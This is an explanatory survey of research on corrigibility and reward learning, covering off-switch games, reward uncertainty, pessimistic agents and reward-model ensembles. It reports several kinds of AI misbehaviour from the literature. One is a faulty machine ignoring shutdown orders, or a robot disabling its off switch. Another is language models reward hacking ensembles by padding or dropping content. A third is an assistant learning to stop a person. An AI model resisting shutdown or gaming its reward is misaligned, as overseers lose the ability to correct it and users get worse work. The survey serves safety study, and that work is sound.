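A longer list of auxiliary utilities would register more harms, but it would also make the condition harder to meet, because *U*₄ averages over the list. If an action switches one auxiliary utility out of *k* from 1 to 0 and leaves the rest unchanged, its impact is only 1/*k*. With *k* = 30, the weight on impact must be more than 60*B* times the weight on the task. If the action changes that one utility's expected value by only 0.01, the required ratio rises to more than 6,000*B*.

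This matters more over many rounds. Nayebi's multi-round theorem requires the safety margins to exceed anything that later rounds could contribute. Raising the weight on impact can achieve this only if the discount factor is below |*c*_min|/(2 + |*c*_min|), which is 1/3 when |*c*_min| is 1 and 1/61 when it is 1/30. Most reinforcement learning uses discount factors above 0.9. For discount factors above the limit, Nayebi proposes clipping the rewards. Penalizing the largest change instead of the average would remove the dependence on *k*, but not on how small a change can be.

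The clauses on waiting, the off-switch and truthfulness don't depend on the auxiliary list. Designers who choose a poor list still get an assistant that asks before it acts, and a person who knows about the vase can say no. But Nayebi included the impact term because a truthful message can leave out details that the person can't see. If the broken vase is one of those details and no auxiliary utility is affected by it, the person may approve the shortcut.

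## Reward uncertainty: guarantees that need the true reward among the candidates

Nayebi's assistant waits for approval because its designers gave waiting its own utility term and weighted it more heavily than the task. An agent without such a term can also have a reason to wait if it is unsure what its designers want and treats their answer as evidence.

### Why an uncertain robot asks

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot with three options. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person, who then allows it or presses the off switch. The robot's goal is to maximize the person's utility, but it has only a belief about that utility. Let *U* be the utility of the action, and let switching off have utility 0.

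Acting at once is worth E[*U*]. If the robot waits, a rational person allows the action exactly when *U* is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(*U*, 0)]. Since max(*U*, 0) is never less than *U* and never less than 0, waiting is at least as good as either alternative. The gain from waiting is

$$\Delta=\mathbb E[\max(U,0)]-\max(\mathbb E[U],0)=\min\bigl\{\mathbb E[\max(U,0)],\ \mathbb E[\max(-U,0)]\bigr\}\;\ge\;0,$$

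and it is strictly positive if the robot thinks that *U* could be positive and could be negative.

Suppose the corridor is closed, so the parcel robot can deliver only by the shortcut. The robot is 95 percent sure that its designers want the reward function they wrote, which gives 1 for either delivery. It assigns the other 5 percent to the function that gives −1 in Broken. The shortcut is worth 9 under the first function and −9 under the second. Taking it is worth 8.1 on average and asking first is worth 8.55, so the robot gains 0.45 by asking.

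The theorem holds for every belief about the reward, provided the robot averages over its whole belief. That belief determines whether the robot waits, and once it waits, a rational person is safe whatever the true reward is.

The person's reliability also matters. If the designers give the wrong answer with probability *e*, asking is worth 8.55 − 9*e*, which exceeds the value of acting only if *e* is below 5 percent. So the designers have to be right more often than the robot already expects to be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find a similar trade-off for a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. They also assume that the robot has no other way to learn about *U*. *The Veto Variable* stresses that a robot with another source for the same information might disable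 the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide.

### A sample with no objection in it

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats the utility function as a random draw from the robot's belief. A program that can't average over the whole belief could average over a few draws instead. If all the drawn functions assign the action positive utility, the program will compute zero gain from waiting rather than acting.

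| Functions drawn | Chance of no objection if 5% of the prior objects | If 1% objects |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 30 | 21% | 74% |
| 300 | under 0.001% | 5% |

In the off-switch game, the robot loses nothing by asking, so designers could tell it to wait whenever there is a tie. But any loss from asking, whether from a short delay or a small chance that the person makes a mistake, breaks the tie in favour of acting. If asking reduces the parcel robot's reward by 0.1, a robot that uses its whole prior always asks, because it gains 0.45. A robot with five draws takes the shortcut without asking 77 percent of the time.

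The sampled gain is 0 in 77 percent of samples, 1.8 in 20 percent and higher in the rest. Its average is about 0.45, which is close to the true gain. An estimate can therefore be nearly unbiased and still lead to the wrong decision about three times out of four.

Rare but severe harms are harder to sample. Suppose the shortcut is worth 9 under 99.9 percent of the prior and −9,000 under the remaining 0.1 percent. Acting is then slightly worse than switching off, and asking is worth almost 9. Thirty draws from the prior include no negative value 97 percent of the time, and the robot would then calculate no benefit from asking.

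All of these failures become less likely with more draws.

### When the prior leaves out the truth

No number of draws helps if the prior gives the true reward no weight. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a simple programming error can cause this. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework behind the off-switch game. It describes what researchers now usually call an assistance game, in which a person and a machine share a reward function that only the person knows. (*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models the shutdown problem as a special case of such a game, by attaching a shutdown instruction to every act.)

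In Carey's example, a hidden parameter θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A safe action is worth 1, and a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50. There is a 10 percent chance that the programmers got a sign wrong, so that the machine calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. The faulty machine is still uncertain about θ and has the correct prior. An order to shut down might change its estimate of θ, but no value of θ would make it obey.

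In 5 percent of cases, the machine is faulty and θ is 1, and the person loses 50. This adds an average loss of 2.5, and the person can never gain more than 2 from the game, so they expect to lose whatever orders they give. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty machine ignores it. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the switch, the person can expect to gain 0.9, but only if the machine can't avoid the situations in which the switch works. Carey also tries giving the machine as much reward for shutting down as it would have received by continuing. This works if avoiding the switch slightly reduces the machine's reward and fails if avoiding it slightly increases the reward.

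The off-switch theorem assumes that the machine's beliefs about the reward are correct, so this machine doesn't contradict it. But Carey argues that people want an off switch mainly for cases where an assumption like this has failed. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately from the rest of the system.

A missing feature has a similar effect. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) consider a robot that receives an order at each step, infers the person's reward weights from the orders so far, and takes the best action under its estimate. With a correct model, the ideal robot of this kind does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, because it can overrule the person's mistakes. But it follows an order only if some set of weights makes that order the best choice.

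Suppose the corridor is open again and the parcel robot's only feature is the discounted number of steps after delivery, which is 9 for the shortcut, 8.1 for the corridor and 0 for waiting. The shortcut is best if the weight on this feature is positive, and waiting is best if it is negative. An order to take the corridor is compatible only with a weight of exactly zero, which makes all three options equally good, so the robot will treat the order as a mistake however often the designers repeat it.

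In simulations with ten actions and ten features, Milli and colleagues found that robots with missing features were less obedient than they should have been, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than necessary but still eventually learned the right weights. These results are a good argument for giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

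Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks how often its estimate from each order alone would have led it to follow that order. If the estimates wouldn't almost always have done so, the robot probably lacks a feature and should keep obeying. The test helped in their simulations, but Carey describes a dangerous robot that passes it. The robot can't tell a good action from a bad one, and performs the bad one whenever it tries to do either. It predicts every order correctly while the person is choosing the good action, but does the bad one once it takes over.

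The robot may not identify the true reward even if it is among the candidates. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyses two goals where every action that is best for the first is also best for the second. If one action is best for the first goal and two are best for the second, seeing the person take the shared action raises the robot's probability for the first goal from one half to at most two thirds, even if the person never errs. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the more basic objection that if some human values can't be compared on a single scale, there is no true utility function for a prior to include. Uncertainty about which utility function a person has doesn't cover the possibility that they have none.

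### When the person knows less than the machine

Even a machine with a perfect prior may have reason to avoid its off switch. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant with code for deleting some files. The person knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

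| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person can't tell whether the code is legacy or modern. They do best by refusing on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agreeing on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. The average payoff is then 1. Under the best joint plan, the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which raises the average payoff to 7/4.

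Garber and colleagues prove that if the person knows everything the assistant knows, always asking is among the best plans. When each knows something the other doesn't, the results are less intuitive. Giving the person more information can make the assistant ask less often, and so can giving the assistant less information or letting the two exchange short messages. The assistant acts without asking when that is better for the person on average. Still, giving the assistant the right uncertainty about what people want isn't enough to ensure that it always asks.

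### A reward function as evidence

For real tasks, designers need a way to construct the set of candidates. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward function that the designers wrote as evidence about the true reward, assuming that designers tend to write functions that work well in the environment they have in mind. In the paper's example, a designer gives a robot a reward function for crossing dirt and grass. When the robot encounters lava, it shouldn't trust what the function implies about lava, because any weight on lava would have worked equally well in an environment without it.

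Let **w** be possible true weights, let φ̃ be the features that the robot collects in training when it follows the designer's function, and let *c* measure how good the designer is at writing such functions. Then

$$P(\mathbf w\mid\text{designer's function})\;\propto\;\frac{e^{\,c\,\mathbf w\cdot\tilde\phi}}{Z(\mathbf w)}\,P(\mathbf w),$$

where *Z*(**w**) adds up the same exponential over every function that the designer could have written. Each term requires the solution to a planning problem, so the exact sum is out of reach. One of the paper's methods replaces it with a sum over a finite sample of functions. The other replaces it with a sum over possible paths.

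The robot then draws a second sample, this time of possible true weights, and chooses the path that does best under the worst of them. To find the worst, it can use the single draw that gives the whole path the lowest reward, or it can pick the lowest-reward draw separately at each step. The second method worked much better, and the researchers suggest that the small sample was the reason. With a separate choice at each step, one draw can penalize lava and another can penalize something else, but with a single choice, one draw has to penalize everything at once. Suppose each of three unfamiliar terrains is bad under an independent quarter of the reward functions. Thirty draws then almost certainly include at least one that penalizes each terrain, but they have only a 38 percent chance of including one that penalizes all three.

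In simulated grids where lava covered 5 percent of the test map and none of the training map, robots that reasoned this way entered lava less often than robots that took the designer's function literally. This was also true when the robots had no feature for lava and worked from 50 numbers describing each square. The improvement was harder to achieve when the reward depended on a classifier's output and the classifier could recognize only the familiar terrains.

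The paper proves no safety guarantee. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state that the method can't do well unless the prior gives weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. For example, if the features were the red, green and blue values of each terrain's colour, probably no weighted sum would express what the designer wanted. Planning for the worst also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold, so the researchers suggest that the robot should ask about such things. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) builds on this method and still needs a prior over true rewards. Its only other requirement is a feasible way to approximate the updated belief.

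### Assistance games with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

Early assistance games had around ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one in Minecraft with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In it, a person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see, and the assistant tries to help.

No program can list all 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, so the assistant uses a neural network that estimates, from what has happened so far, how likely each of ten block types is to belong at each of the 1,100 positions in the grid. This takes 11,000 probabilities instead of one for every goal. The reward adds up block by block, so these probabilities are enough to estimate the immediate reward for placing any block. A second part of the network predicts what the person will do next, and the assistant uses both predictions to plan.

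With simulated people, the assistant built about a quarter of each house and cut the number of actions they needed from 245 to 179. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. When players corrected it by breaking one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them.

The simulated people came from recordings of five players over 18 episodes, combined with a planning program. The training and test goals were different houses from the same dataset. So the results show that an approximate belief can work when the true goal resembles the training goals, but not what the assistant would do for someone who wanted a bridge. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding a simpler assistant only for its own blocks, and warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might learn to stop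 the person from building.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee for a game in which a person and an assistant play *T* rounds. In each round the person has one of *N* possible preferences and takes an action, and the assistant sees the action and responds. For every sequence of preferences fixed in advance, the paper's algorithms earn at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63 percent, of what the best pair of fixed strategies would have earned, minus a shortfall that becomes negligible per round as *T* grows. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share, unless two complexity classes that most researchers believe to be different are equal.

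The assistant in this theorem doesn't need a prior, because it sees the reward after every round. That removes the problem of a missing candidate, but it assumes that the true reward is observable and that mistakes are acceptable while the assistant learns. No round affects the next, so the model can't represent lasting damage such as a broken vase. The running time also grows with *N*, which is manageable for a thousand preferences but not for 10⁴⁰⁰.

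### Planning for the worst plausible world

Some researchers make the class of candidates so large that it must contain the truth. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an agent whose candidates are world-models, programs that predict observations and rewards. The class can include every such program within given limits on time and memory. At each step the agent ranks the models by probability, keeps the most probable ones until their total probability reaches β, and chooses the policy with the best worst case among them. It can also hand the decision to a mentor.

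Their safety theorem is about events that have never happened before. Take any event *E* that a program can recognize within suitable limits. The class then contains a model μ_E that matches the true world until *E* happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. As long as *E* hasn't happened, the evidence can't distinguish μ_E from the truth. If β is high enough to keep μ_E among the top models, causing *E* has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent does something else or asks the mentor. The probability that the agent ever causes *E* before it has a precedent is at most

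$$\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)},$$

where *w*(μ_E) is the prior probability of μ_E. The designers don't have to know what *E* is. They have to set β high enough for it, though. If μ_E has a prior probability of one in a million, keeping the risk below 5 percent requires 1 − β to be 0.00000005 or less.

So μ_E is a model in which event E is harmful, and a rich enough class contains such a model for every event, including events that are actually harmless. The parcel robot's first delivery is also unprecedented, so the same caution could prevent it. The mentor solves this by making deliveries first, and Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and almost stops asking for help.

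Cohen and Hutter say that the agent is tractable only for very simple classes of models, and they hope that approximations will preserve the result. Random sampling would not preserve it, because the proof requires μ_E to be among the agent's models every time. If the agent drew thirty models from its belief instead of keeping the most probable ones, a μ_E with a probability of one in ten thousand would be among them only 0.3 percent of the time.

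Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use a similar idea to check actions that another system proposes. Their candidates are theories, each of which predicts the data and gives a probability that an action will cause harm. The checker ranks the theories by probability and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the checker keeps the true theory at every time. In that case, the highest harm probability that the kept theories give for any action is never below the true one.

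Bengio and colleagues tested this on a ten-lever machine that explodes if a payout is too high. There were 1,024 theories, so the program could calculate the exact probability of each. With a uniform prior, the theorem at δ = 5 percent requires α to be below about 0.00005. When α was close to zero, the checker rejected almost every action, which prevented nearly all explosions but also nearly all reward. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a checker that averaged over all the theories, which has no such guarantee.

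### Looking for the candidates that object

One can reply that nobody has to sample naively. Designers can widen the belief or aim the draws at candidates that would object.

Aiming the draws at reward functions that penalize a plan works well if the prior contains such functions. Suppose the parcel robot takes half its draws from the 5 percent of functions that penalize the shortcut, and corrects for this by weighting each of those draws by 0.1 and each of the others by 1.9. The estimated gain is still about right on average, and the chance that five draws include none of the penalizing functions falls from 77 percent to 3 percent. These functions aren't difficult to find for a single proposed plan, because a fixed plan's value is a weighted sum of the rewards.

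Deciding how much weight an objection deserves is harder. Every action is bad under some conceivable reward function, so a search that ignores plausibility would stop the robot from doing anything, as nearly happened in the lever experiment with a very low α. The robot needs accurate probabilities for unlikely candidates, the ones it has the least evidence about. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to estimate these probabilities and to search for cautious theories (a small ensemble of reward models would approximate the probabilities more crudely). They list several open problems, including how to correct for the networks' errors and how to stop the agent that proposes actions from learning to exploit those errors.

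Widening the belief is simpler but can make the robot less useful. In the off-switch game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot with a wider belief has more reason to wait, but is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. The loss from extra uncertainty grows with the number of actions the robot can choose between. The wider belief also has to include the features that matter. If the robot only considers a wider range of weights on delivery and distance, it still has no weight on vases.

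The prior doesn't have to contain the true reward exactly. Suppose the true value of an action is −*u*, and the prior gives probability *p* to a candidate that values the action within *d* of −*u*, where *d* is less than *u*. If the robot would otherwise act, its gain from asking is at least *p*(*u* − *d*). For the shortcut, *u* is 9. When γ is 0.9, a candidate that differs from the true reward by at most 0.2 in every state values the shortcut within 2 of the truth, so a probability of 1 percent on that candidate makes asking worth at least 0.07. But the candidate has to be close in the states the action leads to. The function the designers first wrote agrees with the true reward in three of the four states, yet it values the shortcut at 9 instead of −9.

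## Ensembles of reward models: which errors a panel can and cannot catch

A robot that weighs several candidate reward functions needs a source for them. Developers of language models usually learn reward functions from human preferences. They show raters two answers to the same prompt, record which one each rater prefers, and train a neural network, called a reward model, to predict the choices. Training several reward models this way gives an ensemble, a short list of reward functions that, with luck, won't all be wrong about the same answers.

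### Learning a reward from comparisons

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference in score into a probability. If *r*(*x*, *y*) is the score of answer *y* to prompt *x*, then

$$P(y_2\text{ preferred to }y_1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(r(x,y_2)-r(x,y_1)\right)}}.$$

A one-point lead means that raters prefer the answer 73 percent of the time, and a two-point lead means 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

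Developers then train the language model to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting away from its original behaviour. The best policy under this objective multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(*r*/λ), where *r* is the answer's score and λ is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to sum to one. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) uses this solution to calculate how much true reward is lost when the score is faulty, and the error enters the formula through the same exponential. If the reward model overrates an answer by one point, the answer's probability relative to accurately scored ones rises by a factor of 2.7 when λ is 1, and by a factor of 22,000 when λ is 0.1. With the weaker penalty, a one-point mistake can turn an answer the original model gave once in 10,000 tries into its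 usual answer.

Researchers call it overoptimization when the score keeps rising while true quality falls. Leo Gao and colleagues introduced the standard experiment for studying it, in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for the true reward and smaller reward models learn from its choices. Optimizing for a small model's score raised the gold score at first and then lowered it.

### Mean, minimum and variance penalty

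Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores of *k* reward models:

$$R_{\text{mean}}=\frac1k\sum_i R_i,\qquad R_{\text{worst}}=\min_i R_i,\qquad R_{\text{var}}=R_{\text{mean}}-\frac ck\sum_i\left(R_i-R_{\text{mean}}\right)^2 .$$

The coefficient *c* sets how much disagreement among the models lowers an answer's score. Suppose five models score three answers, and *c* is 0.5, the value that worked best for Coste and colleagues.

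| Answer | True quality | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | With variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 3 | 3, 3, 2, 3, 4 | 3.0 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Fools one model | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 12 | 3.2 | 1 | −6.5 |
| Fools every model | 1 | 5, 5, 4, 5, 6 | 5.0 | 4 | 4.8 |

Averaging the models' scores ranks the answer that one model overrates above the sound answer, while taking the minimum score or penalizing variance rejects it. All three rules select the answer that every model overrates.

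### What the lowest score certifies

Write *m*(*y*) for the lowest score that any member gives answer *y*. If a reward function *R* is nowhere below *m*, then averaging over the answers of any policy π gives

$$\mathbb E_{\pi}[R]\;\ge\;\mathbb E_{\pi}[m].$$

The inequality holds for each answer, so it holds for every policy at once, including one fitted to the ensemble during training. It needs no correction for selection, unlike the sampling bounds for policies chosen using the sample.

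The functions this covers include every member, every weighted average of members, and functions that match one member on some answers and another member elsewhere. In *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Chenreddy and Delage (2026) prove a version of this for ensembles that estimate the value of actions. They show that taking the lowest estimate for each action is the same as planning for the worst point in a box that has one side per action, running from the lowest estimate for that action to the highest.

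The box can be much larger than the convex hull of the members. Suppose one model scores two answers 2 and 0, and another scores them 0 and 2. A policy that gives each answer half the time is worth 1 under both models and therefore under every mixture of them. But the expected minimum of the two models' scores is 0, because the box also contains a function that gives both answers 0. This extra caution can be useful when the list is short, as it was in the lava experiments of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. But Chenreddy and Delage point out that the box ignores correlations between the errors for different actions, and prefer smaller sets, such as ellipsoids fitted to the estimates.

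At a given answer, the certificate fails exactly when all members overestimate the true reward *R*\*. For a whole policy,

$$\mathbb E_{\pi}[R^{*}]\;\ge\;\mathbb E_{\pi}[m]-\mathbb E_{\pi}\bigl[\max(m-R^{*},0)\bigr],$$

and the last term counts only answers that every member overrates. If 1 percent of a model's answers are of this kind and the lowest score is 5 points too high on each, the term is 0.05. If training then raises their share to 50 percent, the term becomes 2.5. So a measurement on the original model's answers says little about the trained model.

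Coste and colleagues write that if at least one member does not overestimate the true reward, optimizing the minimum will not lead to overoptimization. This is slightly too strong. For example, one answer might have a true reward of 10 and a minimum score of 2, while another has a true reward of 3 and a minimum score of 3. Neither minimum exceeds the true reward, yet optimizing the minimum moves the policy from the first answer to the second, and the true reward drops from 10 to 3. The condition guarantees that the true reward is at least as high as the minimum score, but the true reward can still fall towards that score.

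The members' scores can also have different zero points, because comparisons reveal only differences between answers to the same prompt. Adding a constant to all of a model's scores for one prompt leaves its predictions unchanged. If one member scores every answer to a prompt ten points higher than the others, it will almost never supply the minimum, so an ensemble that uses the minimum effectively loses that member. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that these offsets make minimums and medians meaningless. They fix the scale by adding a small term to the training objective that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero. The mean doesn't have this problem, because adding a constant to one member's scores for a prompt shifts every answer's average equally.

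### Pessimism over a whole confidence set

Statistical theory suggests a more thorough kind of caution. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, begin with a class of reward functions that contains the true one. They find the function that best explains the recorded comparisons, then keep every function that explains them almost as well. If 𝓡(*D*) is this confidence set and *J*(π; *r*) is the value of policy π under *r*, their method chooses

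$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{r\in\mathcal R(D)}\bigl(J(\pi;r)-J(\mu;r)\bigr),$$

where μ is a reference policy. Subtracting its value removes the arbitrary constant.

With high probability, the true reward is in the set, so a policy's worst-case value over the set is no higher than its true value. If the data cover the behaviour of some good policy well, all the functions in the set nearly agree about that policy, so its worst-case value is also close to its true value. Zhan and colleagues prove that, given enough comparisons, the chosen policy is nearly as good as any policy that the data cover. This guarantee is about the true reward, but the "for all" is inner, meaning that the method itself has to consider every function in the set. They note that the minimization over the set is computationally hard in general and propose a relaxed version for practical use.

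An ensemble replaces the confidence set with a few of its members, and training doesn't select those members for pessimism. Suppose raters have compared corridor deliveries with waiting, but nobody has shown them the parcel robot's shortcut. A reward function that gives 1 in Intact and 0 in Start and the Corridor then fits the data whatever it gives in Broken. The confidence set includes a function that gives −1 in Broken, so the pessimistic robot takes the corridor. Five trained networks would each assign Broken a value that the data don't determine. If they have all learned that a delivered parcel is good, those values might be between 0.92 and 1.05. The ensemble's lowest value for the shortcut is then 8.28, compared with 8.1 for the corridor, so the robot takes the shortcut and breaks the vase. More networks would help only if the same training process sometimes produced one that gave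 Broken a low enough value.

Even with the full set, it matters what the designers minimize. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) distinguishes choosing the policy with the best worst case from choosing the most pessimistic value function and following it. Suppose the robot has two candidate reward functions. The first gives 0.89 for either delivery, and the second gives 1 in Intact and −1 in Broken. The first is more pessimistic because its attainable value is 8.01, compared with 8.1 for the second, but it doesn't penalize broken vases. A robot that follows it takes the shortcut, which is worth −9 under the second. Choosing the policy with the best worst case would instead select the corridor, which is worth at least 7.2 under both.

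### How far down the minimum goes

Suppose each member's error is an independent Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The expected minimum of the members' scores is then below the true reward by an amount that grows slowly with the number of members. If the errors instead have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, half of their variance comes from a component that all members share, and taking the minimum leaves that component unchanged.

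| Members | Expected gap below the truth, independent | Correlation 0.5 | Chance that all overestimate, independent | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16σ | 0.82σ | 3.1% | 16.7% |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 1.09σ | 0.1% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 1.77σ | under 10⁻²⁸% | 1.0% |

If the reward models' errors are independent, each extra member halves the chance that all of them overestimate a given answer. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, that chance is 1/(*N* + 1) for *N* members, so going from ten members to a hundred reduces it only about ninefold.

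Experiments in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns only from a fixed dataset, show how large an ensemble may have to be. In *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, An, Moon and colleagues (2021) trained agents on the lowest of *N* value estimates. This beat more elaborate methods on several standard tasks, but on Hopper, a simulated hopping robot, it took 200 to 500 networks. The lowest of 500 independent Gaussian errors is, on average, about three standard deviations below the mean.

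An and colleagues attributed the need for so many networks to the similarity between them. If all the estimates change in the same way as the agent moves away from a recorded action in some direction, they stay close together, and taking the minimum hardly penalizes the move. When the researchers trained the networks to differ in how their estimates change, fewer than 50 were enough. On some datasets, five were enough even without this training. These networks estimate the consequences of actions from recorded rewards, so the counts don't transfer directly to reward models. But they suggest that five similar models may provide much less caution than the formula for independent errors implies.

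### Five models that differ only in their seeds

Coste and colleagues tested ensembles under fairly favourable conditions. They used a gold model with 7 billion parameters to choose between pairs of answers, then trained reward models with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters on those choices. The five models in each ensemble started from the same pretrained network and learned from the same data. They differed only in the random seed, which determined the initial weights of the final layer and the order of the data. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25 percent of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters.

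The first experiments selected the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 sampled answers. Using the ensemble's minimum score or a variance penalty showed no overoptimization, even when some labels were flipped. Using the mean led to overoptimization when labels were flipped. Compared with single reward models, the ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30 percent with clean labels and by up to about 75 percent when some were flipped.

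When the language model was instead trained by reinforcement learning, using the ensemble's minimum score or penalizing variance among its scores reduced overoptimization but didn't remove it. Adding a small penalty for drifting from the original model, with a weight of 0.01, removed it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to do the same, which noticeably reduced performance.

Ensembles handle randomly flipped labels better than any other kind of error, because each model fits the noise a little differently. The experiment had no human raters who shared a preference for long or confident answers, and its gold model was right by definition.

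Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data to look for errors that all members of an ensemble share. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the seed, then fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. The models were about equally accurate on held-out data similar to their training data. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time on both summarization and helpful dialogue.

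Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining did better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. When the researchers used the largest reward models to choose between sampled summaries, the chosen summary beat one from the original model in 85.3 percent of cases with a single reward model, 87.3 percent with an ensemble that shared its pretraining, and 90 percent with an ensemble that didn't. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data made these comparisons, so it may have shared some of the errors. A separate language model with no access to that data also favored the ensembles, but it detected more reward hacking during reinforcement learning than the larger reward model did. Taking the minimum of the members' scores was generally no better than taking the mean.

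Even the more diverse ensembles left some reward hacking untouched:

- In the dialogue task, about 8 percent of the answers in the preference data were lists. After training against the ensemble, about half were.
- Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied passages twice as long from the source.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which makes it harder to say anything false.

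Every member gave these changes higher scores, so the minimum score rose too. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles represent uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected answers, but that training can push the language model far from it, where all members extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues later proved a theorem that fits this pattern. Suppose the reward models are independent draws from some training process, and let *r̄* be the average reward function over that process. As the number of models *n* grows, the true reward of the policy trained on their mean approaches that of the policy trained on *r̄*, with a gap that shrinks like 1/√*n*. If *r̄* equals the true reward, a large enough ensemble removes the damage. Otherwise, the trained policy converges to the one that exploits the shared error. The 1/√*n* rate is also multiplied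 by a constant, which is about 5 billion in their worst-case formula for scores between −1 and 1 and λ = 0.1.

### How many votes a panel really has

Error correlation gives a simple way to count members. If *J* judges have errors with equal variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of their mean error is σ²/*J*_eff, where

$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}.$$

A panel's effective size is the number of independent judges that would do as well. Ten judges with a correlation of ρ = 0.5 have an effective size of about 1.8. Adding judges can't raise the effective size above 1/ρ, which here is 2.

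In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how many independent judges a panel of nine language models was equivalent to. The models came from seven families and included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. In the main test, they judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6.

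The panel was right on 72.0 percent of the questions and its best member on 71.8 percent. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 percent. Cleverer ways of weighting the votes, some of which used the correct answers, closed at most 11 percent of this gap. All nine judges were wrong together on 5.1 percent of the questions, and when they were unanimous they were right only 90.9 percent of the time. Some of these shared errors may be defensible readings, because Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree. But the panel's effective size was also about 2 on a different task, choosing the better of two answers.

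### Why the scores can't reveal a shared error

One might hope to find shared errors by studying the scores more closely. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proves that this can't work without further assumptions. Write judge *j*'s score for an answer as

$$r_j=q+b_j+e_j,$$

where *q* is the answer's true quality, *b*ⱼ is a constant for the prompt and *e*ⱼ is the judge's error. Now take any function *h* of the answers that averages zero, and replace *q* with *q* + *h* and every *e*ⱼ with *e*ⱼ − *h*. All the scores stay the same. So no calculation from the scores can determine whether the answers that *h* favours are really better or whether all the judges merely overrate them.

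If *h* is positive for lists and negative for everything else, the same scores could arise either because raters find lists more helpful or because the judges share a bias towards lists. This resembles the corrupted-reward problem of Everitt and colleagues, where an agent observes the same rewards in two worlds with opposite true rewards.

Disagreement between the judges doesn't help, because it measures a different part of the error. With equal constants, its expected size is

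$$\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho),$$

which falls as the correlation rises. Four judges with independent errors disagree a lot, but their mean is fairly accurate. Four judges with a correlation of 0.9 disagree only a tenth as much, and the variance of their mean error is 3.7 times as high. A variance penalty would therefore treat the second panel's scores as more trustworthy.

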